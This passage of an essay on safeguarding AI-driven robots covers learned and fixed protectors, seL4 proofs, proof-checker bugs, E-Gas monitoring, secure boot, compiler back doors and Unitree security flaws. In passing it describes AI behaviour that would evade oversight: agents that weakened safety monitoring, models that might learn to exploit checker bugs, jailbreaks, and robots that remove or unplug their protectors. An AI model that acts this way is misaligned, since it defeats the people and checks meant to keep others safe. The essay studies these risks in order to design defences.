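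This works only if the designer keeps the fixed rules as strict as they would be without the learned part, and designers may be tempted to relax them. A learned part that can only restrict the robot can't make exceptions to the rule that keeps hammers half a metre from people. For the robot to hand someone a hammer, the designer would have to drop that rule and let the learned part decide when a hammer is dangerous. If it missed a dangerous case, someone could get hurt. The blueberry case is similar, because no fixed rule covers it. The regress therefore remains for any harm that only the learned part can recognise.

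### When refusing to act does harm

A mistaken restriction could injure or kill someone. The learned part might forbid all further movement while the robot is holding a patient halfway out of bed or bringing an inhaler to someone who can't breathe.

Blycha and colleagues recognise a commercial version of this problem, in which a wrongful restriction makes a company break a contract. They propose that the contracts limit how far the learned component may narrow the agent's authority. For a robot, the equivalent would be a short list of actions that the learned component can never block, such as lowering a load gently or sitting down. The fixed rules would still apply to those actions. Such a list can cover the robot's own ways of stopping safely, but no designer can list every emergency in which a person might need help.

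RoboGuard doesn't quite have a restrict-only design, but a designer could write some constraints by hand and let the language model add others. Each addition would either shrink the set of acceptable plans or leave it unchanged. However, temporal logic can require actions as well as forbid them. For example, the formula F goto(region_2) means the robot must eventually go to region 2. If the language model added that formula by mistake, the algorithm would reject every plan that never went there. The designer would therefore need to accept only prohibitions from the language model.

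### LogicGuard

A learned protector that also removes rules raises a different problem. In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), one language model chooses the robot's actions and another, the critic, reviews complete runs afterwards. The critic writes temporal-logic rules to prevent the mistakes it finds, and fixed software enforces them from then on. For example, one rule stops an agent in the video game Minecraft from making a second wooden pickaxe.

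With LogicGuard, a simulated robot completed 72 of 100 household tasks, up from 47. Part of the gain may come from practice on the same tasks, because the critic reviewed failed tasks in up to two rounds. In Minecraft, the share of failed actions dropped from 23 to 4.5 per cent.

These rules mostly make the agent more efficient. LogicGuard can also enforce safety rules written by experts, but the experiments used only the critic's rules. The critic writes rules only about situations that have already come up. That is acceptable for rules about pickaxes, but a household robot's protector should be able to prevent even the first injury.

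LogicGuard also drops a rule if the agent runs into it too often, because the rule may be blocking useful work. If the same policy applied to a rule that protected people, a robot could get rid of the rule by repeatedly trying to break it. Under the Autonomy Under Law proposal, the software could suggest dropping the rule, but a person would have to approve the change.

LogicGuard falls back on a minimal set of handwritten rules when its rules leave the agent with no permitted action. The critic later revises the rules that caused the deadlock. This is a sensible response, and a robot could use it too as long as its handwritten rules were enough to keep people safe.

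### Learned safeguards in 2026

Designs from 2026 differ in what they let the protector read. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeGate, which extracts safety-relevant details from the user's command and applies a fixed test to accept or reject it. If SafeGate accepts the command, it sets conditions that must hold while the robot works and conditions for aborting the task. In tests that included 230 benchmark tasks, SafeGate accepted far fewer defective commands than earlier systems while still accepting most harmless ones.

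SafeGate uses the user's message, so it is more likely than RoboGuard to identify why someone wants a hammer. But the message can mislead the software that extracts the details, and the fixed test can't correct a wrong detail. RoboGuard avoids that risk by ignoring the message, so it has less information about the request.

Google DeepMind uses the same model for planning and some protection. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model released in July 2026 that talks to users, plans tasks and directs another model that moves the robot. It can also refuse unsafe actions, ask for human help when it is uncertain, and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. It is built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model (Google DeepMind, 2026). One advantage of a single model is that it has access to both the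 request and the plan. However, a jailbreak that changes what it plans might also change what it refuses. RoboGuard's isolated protector is designed to prevent this.

For the version of its software that runs on the robot itself, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends combining a reasoning model, which assesses what is safe in context, with simpler controllers for collisions, balance and force, and with safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware. If the reasoning model fails to detect that someone is too close, the lower layers may still prevent a collision, but they wouldn't help with the blueberry.

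Some robot makers are also adopting a form of the restrict-only principle. Blycha and colleagues report that Figure and Skild AI are building with OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining AI agents. OpenShell limits which computer systems an agent can use, and a person must review a proposed change that would give the agent access to new systems requiring credentials. This can prevent a robot's software from extending its own access, but it doesn't check whether a movement is safe, so the robot still needs a protector at the motors.

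## What protects a fixed protector from its own faults?

A protector that sits at the motors and never learns can still fail. Its designers may have made a mistake, which every copy has from the first day, or a part may break after years of service. Engineers use mathematical proofs to rule out design mistakes and repeated tests to catch broken parts. But someone or something has to check the proofs and run the tests, so the regress continues for at least one more step.

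### Proving an operating system correct

The braking rule is a single calculation, so engineers can prove its code correct fairly easily. But that code usually shares a computer with other programs, and an operating system divides the memory and processor time among them. If the learned controller runs on the same computer, a bug in the operating system could let the controller overwrite the braking rule or leave the rule no time to run. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code. At the usual estimate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, each has many thousands of bugs.

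The seL4 microkernel is an attempt to avoid such faults. A microkernel contains only the part of an operating system that needs full control of the hardware. It leaves file storage, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs and keeps those programs apart. As a result, seL4 is only about 10,000 to 12,000 lines long. In 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves exactly as specified, the first such proof for an operating-system kernel.

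One later proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translates between them. Others show that, under the specification, a program running on seL4 can't change another program's data without permission, interfere with its access to resources, or learn its secrets. Not every type of processor has all of these proofs. For a robot, the ban on changing data matters most because it keeps the learned controller from rewriting the braking rule.

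The braking rule also has to run on time. A newer version of seL4 can limit each program's use of the processor, for example by allowing a network driver 2 microseconds in every 10. In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a proof that this version's code matches its specification on one family of processors.

The original proof took 11 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. That is a practical reason for Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small.

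The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that more than 15 years of testing and use have turned up no case where the verified code departs from its specification. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. In 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone running seL4, and none succeeded. By Anderson's argument a failed attack proves little, so the proof and the long record in use are better evidence than the hackers' failure.

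### What the proof assumes

The proof covers less than the whole computer. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people still have to take on trust:

- about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors, and a similar amount on others
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up
- the hardware, including the caches that hold copies of recently used memory
- any device that reads and writes memory directly, without going through the processor

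Robots' cameras and network cards often access memory directly for speed, so a faulty camera driver could overwrite the kernel even if the kernel has been proved correct. Engineers can verify the driver as well, or use hardware that restricts which memory the device can reach.

One of these assumptions failed in practice. Version 16 fixed a fault on some 32-bit Arm processors that let a program crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped. All earlier versions had the fault, including the verified ones, because the proof assumes that cache operations work correctly. The program needed permissions that the two standard toolkits for building seL4 systems don't grant. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes a later release that followed an audit of code the proofs don't cover. Anthropic reported a number of the problems fixed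 in that release.

If the kernel crashed on the wheeled robot, the braking rule would stop running too. Spring-loaded brakes that need a constant signal to stay open would close and stop the robot, but brakes that wait for a command would let it roll on and possibly hurt someone.

The specification may also be wrong. Heiser points out that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect, because those expectations are informal. Even if engineers proved that the overloaded robot's protector brakes at 0.71 metres, the robot would still hit the wall.

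### Who checks the proof checker?

A person couldn't reliably check 200,000 lines of proof by hand, so seL4's developers used a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people write proofs and checks them. That makes the proof assistant part of the trusted base.

The usual way to limit the damage is to have a very small part of the proof assistant do all the checking. A proof may come from a mathematician, a search program or an AI model, but it ends up as a series of steps that each follow one of a fixed set of rules. A small program can check the steps one by one, regardless of how they were found. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) calls this the de Bruijn criterion and mentions HOL Light, a proof assistant with a checker only several hundred lines long. Sha's sorting example works the same way.

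Even a small checker can contain a bug that makes it accept a false proof. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes three ways to guard against this: test the checker, write a second one independently, or prove the checker correct. Testing helps least, because these bugs are rare and tend to occur in cases the developers never thought of.

In the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean, another proof assistant, tested how well its independent checkers work. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, describes the bug in its release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The bug let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, true or false. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have that bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who had discovered the bug in Lean, wrote a false proof that exploited both. By then nanoda had a fix, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

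Less than four weeks later, the Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) listed several more bugs. OpenAI's internal models had helped find one of them, and an OpenAI agent had written two false proofs that exploited it. nanoda caught both proofs, but a false proof based on another bug got past both nanoda and Lean's own checker.

It's hard to predict which checkers will share a mistake. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that the Lean4Lean checker probably has some of the same bugs as Lean's own, because its author derived it directly from that code. Yet the Lean FRO believes that Lean4Lean didn't have the bug that caused the other two to fail. A second checker is still well worth having, but multiplying the two error rates together would wrongly treat the checkers as independent.

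Those checkers also have to examine the same version of what they check. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) reviews the checks on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Lean's own checker and several independent ones accepted the proof. One of them, nanoda, checked 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) and found no errors. According to the paper, though, matching file counts don't establish that two checks ran on the same version. Robot makers face the same problem when they update their software, because a proof about last month's braking code doesn't cover today's code if it has changed.

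Proving the checker correct is the most thorough approach. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) reports that a project called Candle has already done this for HOL Light. It is harder for proof assistants with richer logics, because the proof first requires many facts about the logic.

This also has a limit, because Gödel showed that a consistent logical system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. A proof that Lean's logic is free of contradictions therefore has to assume something stronger. The existing proof assumes standard set theory and that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. The chain of proofs ends in axioms that mathematicians accept without proof. The seL4 Foundation remarks that if the axioms behind its own proof were inconsistent, the consequences for mathematics would be much more serious than the loss of one kernel's proof.

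For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the software engineer kirancodes ran large numbers of unusual inputs through a verified data-compression program and found a memory error. The proof didn't cover the code that contained the error, which was Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run.

The seL4 Foundation advises people to worry more about a proof's assumptions than about the proof checker. This is good advice when engineers write the proof in good faith, because they are very unlikely to trigger one of these bugs by accident. One of the August bugs, for example, required a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory and a deliberate attempt to corrupt it. The advice is weaker if an AI model writes the proof, especially if its training rewarded it whenever a checker accepted its proof. Such a model might learn to look for bugs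 in the checker. To guard against this, the engineers could use several up-to-date checkers and rerun them whenever someone finds a new bug. They can do this before the robot moves, so a slow checker does no harm.

### Three levels in a car

No proof can stop a wire from breaking. Car makers had to deal with this when they replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with electronics, because a fault in the computer could make a car accelerate on its own. A working group of the German car industry association, the VDA, produced a standard design called E-Gas, short for "electronic gas pedal". The engineer nvdungx, in *EGAS Architecture Concept*, describes its three levels:

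1. Level 1 runs the engine. It reads the pedal and the sensors and sends out commands.
2. Level 2 compares the inputs and outputs of level 1 and steps in when they don't fit, for example when the engine is pulling much harder than the pedal position allows.
3. Level 3 checks the computer that runs the other two levels, with the help of a separate chip.

Texas Instruments, which makes control chips, considers the design suitable for machines other than engines if it fits their timing, surroundings and means of detecting faults. On the wheeled robot, the learned controller would be level 1 and the braking rule would be level 2.

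Level 3 is necessary because levels 1 and 2 can share a processor, and damage to it could make both fail. A plain watchdog timer wouldn't detect that the processor was calculating incorrectly, so E-Gas uses questions and answers. A separate chip sends a question, the processor works out the answer by running test data through its monitoring software or a copy of it, and the chip compares the result with its stored answer. The patent *Method and arrangement for the mutual monitoring of control units* describes the same exchange as a check on whether the level 2 software runs in the right order and works properly.

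For the braking rule, one question might be "speed 1.5 metres per second, free space 0.70 metres", with the stored answer "brake". Another might keep the same speed but give 0.75 metres of free space, with the stored answer "carry on". The chip needs both kinds of question, because a broken rule that always answered "carry on" would pass the second every time. If the rule's answers are wrong, the chip can shut the motors off without help from the main computer.

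The separate chip can be simple because it only looks up answers. It doesn't need to calculate a stopping distance or recognize a wall. This depends on the protector being fixed. If level 2 learned something new every night, some of the right answers might change, and someone would have to decide on new ones, which would be the original problem again. The learned controller at level 1 can change freely because it doesn't have to answer any of these questions.

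A correct answer still doesn't show that the motors will stop, because a switch could be stuck when the computer tries to brake. Nvdungx's summary therefore includes a rule that the car must test its shut-off paths in every driving cycle, which runs from starting the engine to stopping it. A robot could do the same each morning by cutting the power to its wheels and confirming that they don't turn. A warehouse robot that runs for weeks without a break has no driving cycle, so its owner would have to schedule the test. A humanoid would have to sit down before the test so that it doesn't fall when the power is cut.

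Designers also have to decide how soon to treat a suspected fault as real. E-Gas treats a defect as "assumed" until it has lasted long enough to count as "confirmed", which prevents a brief electrical disturbance from stopping a car on a motorway. If the wheeled robot waited half a second for confirmation at top speed, it would travel 0.75 metres, further than its normal stopping distance, so it would have to slow down as soon as a fault was assumed.

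The separate chip might also fail. The main computer can check it by giving a wrong answer on purpose and seeing whether the chip detects the error. Since the two test each other, no fourth level is needed to test the chip.

### Why car engineers stop at two faults

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, gives engineers a rule for when to stop adding protectors. It classifies faults by how many must occur together to endanger someone. A single-point fault is dangerous by itself because no protector covers it. A dual-point failure requires two independent faults, such as a controller that accelerates for no reason and a protector that fails to intervene.

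One of those two faults can be present for years, because a car with a failed protector drives normally until its controller malfunctions. Under the standard, a fault is latent if neither a safety mechanism detects it nor the driver notices it within a set time. Designers have to keep such faults rare, usually by testing the protector. One of the E-Gas principles similarly requires that a single error leave the car controllable even when it combines with a latent one. Nvdungx takes this to mean that a second safeguard has to detect the failure of the first.

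The standard lets engineers count combinations of three or more faults as safe unless the safety concept for that particular vehicle shows that they matter. An accident caused by a failed tester normally takes three faults: the tester fails, then the protector fails unnoticed, and then the controller goes wrong. So in practice car engineers check the protector but usually don't check the tester in the same way, which ends the regress at the second level.

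Such an accident is still possible under the standard, which relies on triple faults being too rare to justify the extra equipment. Simple arithmetic shows when that is reasonable.

### Working out the rates

Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot's controller develops a dangerous fault once every 100,000 hours on average, and its protector fails once every million hours. An accident happens if the controller develops a fault while the protector is not working. The robot runs for 10,000 hours before its maker replaces everything.

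If nobody ever tests the protector, the probability that it is dead rises steadily from zero to 10⁻⁶ × 10,000, or 1 per cent. On average it is dead 0.5 per cent of the time, so the accident rate is

10⁻⁵ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Now suppose a tester checks the protector every 10 hours, and the robot stops for repair if the protector is dead. A breakdown then goes unnoticed for only 5 hours on average. The protector is dead 10⁻⁶ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the time, and the accident rate falls to

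10⁻⁵ × 5 × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

That is a thousand times lower, but it assumes that the tester always works. Suppose the tester also breaks down at 10⁻⁶ per hour and nobody ever checks it. For this to matter, the tester has to fail before the protector does, since otherwise it would catch the protector's failure. The probability that both have failed in that order by hour *t* is about (10⁻⁶ × *t*)² / 2. Averaged over 10,000 hours, this comes to

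(10⁻⁶ × 10,000)² / 6 = 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

Multiplying by the controller's fault rate gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ extra accidents per hour, for a total of about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The last column of the table applies each rate to 100,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year.

| Arrangement | Accidents per hour | Accidents in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| No protector | 10⁻⁵ | 4,000 a year |
| Protector that nobody tests | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 a year |
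| Protector tested every 10 hours, tester never checked | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | one in 11 or 12 years |
| Protector tested every 10 hours, tester never fails | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | one in 50 years |

A third level that checked the tester could at best move the fleet from the third row to the fourth. That would prevent about one accident every 15 years among 100,000 robots, and the extra equipment would have its own faults. ISO 26262 suggests a target below 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures in its most demanding category. The untested protector misses that target by a factor of five, but the tested one meets it easily without a third level.

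The money would probably do more good spent on a better test. If the test missed a tenth of the ways the protector can break, those faults would stay hidden for the full 10,000 hours. They would add 5 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, or two a year in the fleet. That is about 30 times the harm from leaving the tester unchecked.

This chain is the harmless kind that Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe, because the controller usually works properly even when its protector has failed, and the protector usually works even when its tester has failed.

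### When the arithmetic fails

The calculation holds only for random, independent faults. It doesn't cover a common-cause failure, such as a power surge that damages the controller and the protector together.

Testing also doesn't catch mistakes in the design. If the designers overestimated how hard the brakes can slow the robot, they would probably use the same wrong figure to calculate the stored answers. The protector would then match every stored answer, and the robot would still hit the wall. Testing checks whether a protector has changed since it left the factory, so it can't replace proof and a careful review of the proof's assumptions.

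Learned misbehaviour can make the controller's dangerous faults common. Suppose a bad update makes every robot in the fleet drive at walls several times an hour. The protector then has to save the robot again and again, so if it breaks down, a crash follows within minutes, long before the next 10-hour test. The accident rate is roughly the protector's own fault rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 400 crashes a year across the fleet. Testing every 10 hours hardly helps, and adding further levels that work at the same pace wouldn't help either.

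Designers could run the test many times a second, as a question-and-answer check can, so that the robot stops before it reaches the wall. Or they could make most protector breakdowns stop the robot automatically, for example by using brakes that stay released only while a working protector keeps sending a signal. The relevant fault rate is the rate of breakdowns that leave the robot moving, which good design can make much lower than the overall rate.

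An attacker can disable the tester, then the protector, and then take over the controller, all in one afternoon, without waiting for three rare faults to coincide.

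## What protects a fixed protector from tampering and bad updates?

A protector that never learns can still be replaced or rewritten. The braking rule is a few lines of code and a few numbers in a computer's memory, and anyone who can write to that memory could change 0.71 metres to 0.07. The robot would then hit the wall at full speed, because it travels 0.15 metres before its brakes act. This is why Anderson's panel listed resistance to tampering as a separate requirement for a reference monitor.

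In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published flaws in the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaws let an intruder take complete control of the computer that runs the robot's movements. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could disable collision detection and other safety checks on a machine weighing about 90 pounds. An intruder who can switch off those checks can do so whether or not they learn.

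### The chain of trust at start-up

The usual defence against altered software is a digital signature. The maker signs a program with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that program. If someone changes even a single digit of the program, the check fails. The public key can't produce new signatures, so the maker can safely put a copy in every robot.

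A robot with secure start-up checks signatures each time someone switches it on:

1. The main chip runs a short program that the factory built into it permanently, together with the maker's public key.
2. That program checks the signature on the loader, the software that starts the operating system, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
3. The loader checks the operating system in the same way.
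4. The operating system checks the braking rule.

If someone has altered the braking rule on the robot's disk, the last check fails and the robot refuses to drive.

Engineers choose where this regress ends. Each program checks the next one, but nothing checks the first. Engineers choose that program because it is short enough to examine thoroughly and because nobody can change it without replacing or physically altering the chip. The checks are also simple, since the loader only has to confirm that the operating system's signature is valid, without understanding the operating system itself.

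The first program and its key belong to the trusted base, so the chip maker has to get them right. Even specialists make mistakes. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip. That flaw now has a patch, but if a flaw is in the permanent part of a chip, a corrected design only helps chips made afterwards.

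The chain also depends on whoever holds the private key. If a thief copies the key, every robot with the matching public key will accept the thief's software as genuine. Even an honest holder can sign a bad program. For example, the signature on a rule that brakes at 0.71 metres would be valid, although the overloaded robot needs 1.28 metres.

Finally, the mathematics behind the signatures must remain secure. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. But a robot may work for a decade or more, and if its chip can check only one kind of signature, it can't switch to another when someone breaks that kind.

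Secure start-up does not catch tampering that happens while the robot is running. An intruder who breaks in after the checks may be able to change the braking rule in working memory, and the change would last until the next restart. Preventing this takes something like the seL4 kernel, which keeps programs from overwriting one another, or a separate chip for the protector.

### Corrupted tools

A signature does not help if the program was corrupted before the maker signed it. Engineers write the braking rule as readable source code, and a compiler translates it into machine code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed that a compiler can add harmful code that leaves no trace in the source code.

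Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the program that checks passwords, it made that program accept an extra password known to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the rebuilt compiler. He could then delete them from the source. People could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong, and rebuilding the compiler from clean source would produce another corrupted one.

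Thompson's lecture also has a harmless example of the same effect. A programmer tells the compiler once which number stands for a certain character, rebuilds it, and then deletes the number from the source. Every later version has the number because each compiler builds it into the next. Thompson calls this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen". A protector that never learns can therefore contain something that its source code doesn't show.

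He concludes, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, that would rule out trusting any robot on sale, since he says the same trick would work in other software tools and even in the instructions built into a processor.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offers a more practical answer, which uses a second compiler to check the first. In the common case where the suspect compiler was built from its own source code, the test works like this:

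1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with an independent compiler.
2. The result is a new compiler. Its machine code differs from the suspect's, because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
3. Use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
4. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The two files are identical if the suspect compiler is unaltered, because compilers that behave the same way produced both from the same source. If the suspect contains an alteration like Thompson's, the files differ, because the independent compiler would not add it. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, and a small compiler with a deliberate corruption, which the test detected.

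The main assumption is that the second compiler contains nothing hidden that would affect this test. That compiler may be slow, or useless for any other purpose. The suspect compiler must also always give the same output for the same input. Someone still has to read the source code, because a match shows only that the machine code corresponds to it.

The second compiler could also be corrupted. Wheeler points out that using it to build everything would only move the problem, because an attacker would then need to corrupt only that compiler. Using it as a separate check means that an attacker has to corrupt both. The two compilers can share some mistakes, although shared mistakes are a real problem for proof checkers. Two compilers might well have the same ordinary bug, but they are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-copying back door by accident. An attacker could put it in both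 on purpose, but repeating the test with more compilers makes that harder.

Attacks on compilers do happen. Wheeler mentions a virus discovered in 2009 that altered compilers for the programming language Delphi so that they infected every program they translated.

Engineers could also protect a short braking rule by proving that its machine code matches its source, as seL4's developers did, or by checking its few dozen machine instructions by hand. A learned protector is harder to check because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers produced by training, not from source code that a reviewer could read. Repeating the training often gives slightly different numbers, so a bit-by-bit comparison may fail even without tampering.

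### Flaws in commercial robots

Some robots on sale lack even the basic checks. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports ten weaknesses in Unitree's Go2, a four-legged robot used in research, teaching and inspection. One was that its main computer didn't enforce secure start-up, so someone with physical access could install altered system software, and the owner couldn't verify what the robot was running. Even if engineers proved a braking rule correct and installed it on such a robot, the proof wouldn't show that the robot was still running that rule a week later.

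Unitree's updates had a related flaw. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a disclosure by a group of security researchers, reported in February that the robots couldn't distinguish Unitree's updates from ones somebody else had altered. Unitree encrypted its updates, but encryption is meant to hide an update's contents and doesn't prove who made it. AHA! suggested signatures as a remedy. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, states that the flaw appeared to affect all of the company's current products. At the time, nobody had publicly described a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge. AHA! published without notifying Unitree, citing the company's past hostility to such reports.

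Keys that every robot shares are another weakness, because a secret recovered from one robot works on all of them. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found such keys in the G1, even though they considered its security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that researchers recovered a fixed key protecting one layer of the G1's encryption, but couldn't fully break another layer that depended on the robot's hardware, even after more than 500 attempts.

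Shared flaws also let an attack spread. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw in two four-legged models and two humanoids that gave an attacker complete control by radio. According to the researchers who found it, a compromised robot could then take over others within Bluetooth range without human help. Different models can be vulnerable to the same attack because they have so much in common. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) notes that the G1 shares its cloud services and the design of its firmware (the software built into a device) with Unitree's four-legged robots. If the protectors in a fleet share a flaw like this, an attacker could disable them all in one campaign, a large-scale common-cause failure.

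An attack using the flaws that Laflamme published in 2026 could also spread from robot to robot, although he tested this on only two robots in one room. Unitree fixed its cloud service in July, before he published, which broke the attack he had demonstrated. In late August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed which firmware version, if any, fixed the flaws in the robots themselves. Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., but Laflamme hasn't tested it.

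More than one company has this problem. Modern Robotics & A.I. also describes three flaws in the controller app for the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. One let anyone on the robot's internal network steer it and operate its emergency stop, and another could prevent the real operator from regaining control. Spain's cybersecurity agency reported that there was no fix yet. An operator whose only stop button works through that app could lose it when an intruder takes over, so a robot also needs a stop that doesn't depend on the network.

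### The patching dilemma

A protector that nobody can change keeps its flaws for as long as the robot lasts. Patches can fix those flaws, but they make the protector only as safe as whoever controls the updates.

Unpatched flaws are common in robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a public database, launched in December 2026, in which only 127 of 255 robot flaws had a confirmed fix, compared with 90 per cent of flaws in AI software. Some of the others may have unconfirmed fixes. Even formally proven software can need patches. A robot with an older version of seL4 built permanently into one of the affected Arm chips would always have the crash fault.

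Patches from the official source can be dangerous too. Wheeler describes how a developer at the software company Borland added a secret account with a known password to its InterBase database around 1994. Official releases included the account until 2001. Outside programmers found it within six months of the source code becoming public. One of InterBase's creators thought the developer had meant no harm, but anyone who knew the password could take control of the database. A signature would not have helped, since the releases came from Borland.

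The table compares three ways of controlling changes to a protector.

| Arrangement | What an attacker needs | How the maker fixes a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only hardware | Physical access to each robot | Sends someone to replace a part in each robot |
| Signed updates | The signing key, or an insider who can use it | Sends one update to the whole fleet |
| Updates that two parties must sign | Both keys, or a bad change that both parties approve | Sends one update after both parties agree |

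Read-only hardware suits short rules that are unlikely to change. A worm that spreads by radio can't rewrite them. But correcting the number 0.71 in 100,000 robots would take 100,000 visits, and each robot would remain dangerous until a technician arrived.

Signed updates make repairs quick, but a thief with the signing key can send a bad update to the whole fleet just as quickly. The maker can limit the damage from its own mistakes by updating a hundred robots first and waiting before it updates the rest, but a thief would skip that step. An attacker could also reinstall an old version with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. To prevent this, the chip can keep a version counter that only goes up and reject any version below it.

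Requiring two signatures helps if the parties are really separate. Suppose, for illustration, that each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen each year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.01 per cent. If both keys are in the same office, one burglar could take both, and the second key adds almost no protection. The second party also has to examine the update before signing it. At Borland, a colleague who approved every release without reading the code would have approved the one containing the secret account.

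The drawback is that either party can delay an urgent repair. Designers could reduce this problem by letting one party tighten a limit alone while requiring both to loosen it. The maker could then halve its whole fleet's top speed within an hour of discovering a brake fault, but would need the other party's agreement to raise it again.

Read-only hardware and signed updates also work well together. A permanent circuit could make the wheeled robot brake at 0.71 metres or earlier, whatever an update specifies. Signed updates could lengthen that distance to 1.28 metres when the robot starts carrying heavier loads. Someone who stole the signing key could make the robots brake too early and get little work done, but couldn't make them brake later than 0.71 metres. If the maker later fitted better brakes and wanted a shorter distance, the technician fitting them could also replace the circuit.

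None of these arrangements guarantees that an update arrives. If the protector's updates pass through the robot's main computer, an intruder there can't forge updates but can block real ones. To limit this, the protector could stop the robot after 30 days without a signed message from the maker, but then the whole fleet would stop if the maker went out of business.

### No write access

A robot that had learned to care about people might seem to need less of this protection. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tested the idea in a small simulated world. A neural network there can give people water, which may be poisoned, or earn reward from a task of its own. It learns to judge how acceptable each action is for the people affected, and a gate blocks the actions it judges unacceptable. In one version, the software accepts a further learning step only if the network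 still makes the required judgements by a set margin. The protected networks did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

That success depends on safeguards. The network's own reward can't override its care "while the update rule and the execution gate remain protected", and the network can't modify the fixed definition of harm. Balogh has no general result on whether the network would choose to keep these safeguards if it could remove them. The learned care therefore still relies on a fixed protector, which someone has to keep out of the network's reach.

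OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Telling a robot to leave its protector alone is a weak defence if the robot can misread its instructions. It is safer to give the robot no write access to its protector, so that it can't alter the protector even if it misunderstands.

For the wheeled robot, this means putting the braking rule on its own chip. The main computer sends proposed commands to the chip but can't change its code, numbers or public key. The main computer also can't change the distance sensor's settings, since a sensor that doubles every distance it reports would be as bad as a changed rule. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend separating safety-critical movement control from the software that users interact with.

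The main computer can safely read the braking distance, which helps it plan routes that don't trigger the brakes. An intruder could read it too, but the robot can still stop in time because the braking rule doesn't rely on secrecy.

Robots can also physically change hardware, which ordinary software can't do. A humanoid with capable hands could unplug its protector, press a service button on its own back, or do either to the robot next to it. If a wheeled robot's brakes engage whenever the protector's signal stops, unplugging the protector would stop the robot immediately. The service port can have a lock whose key the robot never handles.

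Write access can also come through the tools that build the protector. An AI agent that writes the protector's next update can change the protector before anyone signs the update, even if the finished robot has no connection to that chip. In that case, the second signature should come from someone who has read the change and rebuilt the program with separate tools.

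## Do more protectors help, in a chain or in a group?

Requiring two signatures on an update works because a thief then needs two keys. Designers can likewise combine several protectors that rarely fail at the same time, rather than look for one that never fails. The protectors can form a group whose members vote or test one another, or a chain in which each oversees the next. How much this helps depends mostly on whether their mistakes are independent, and protectors that learn often make correlated mistakes.

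### Voting

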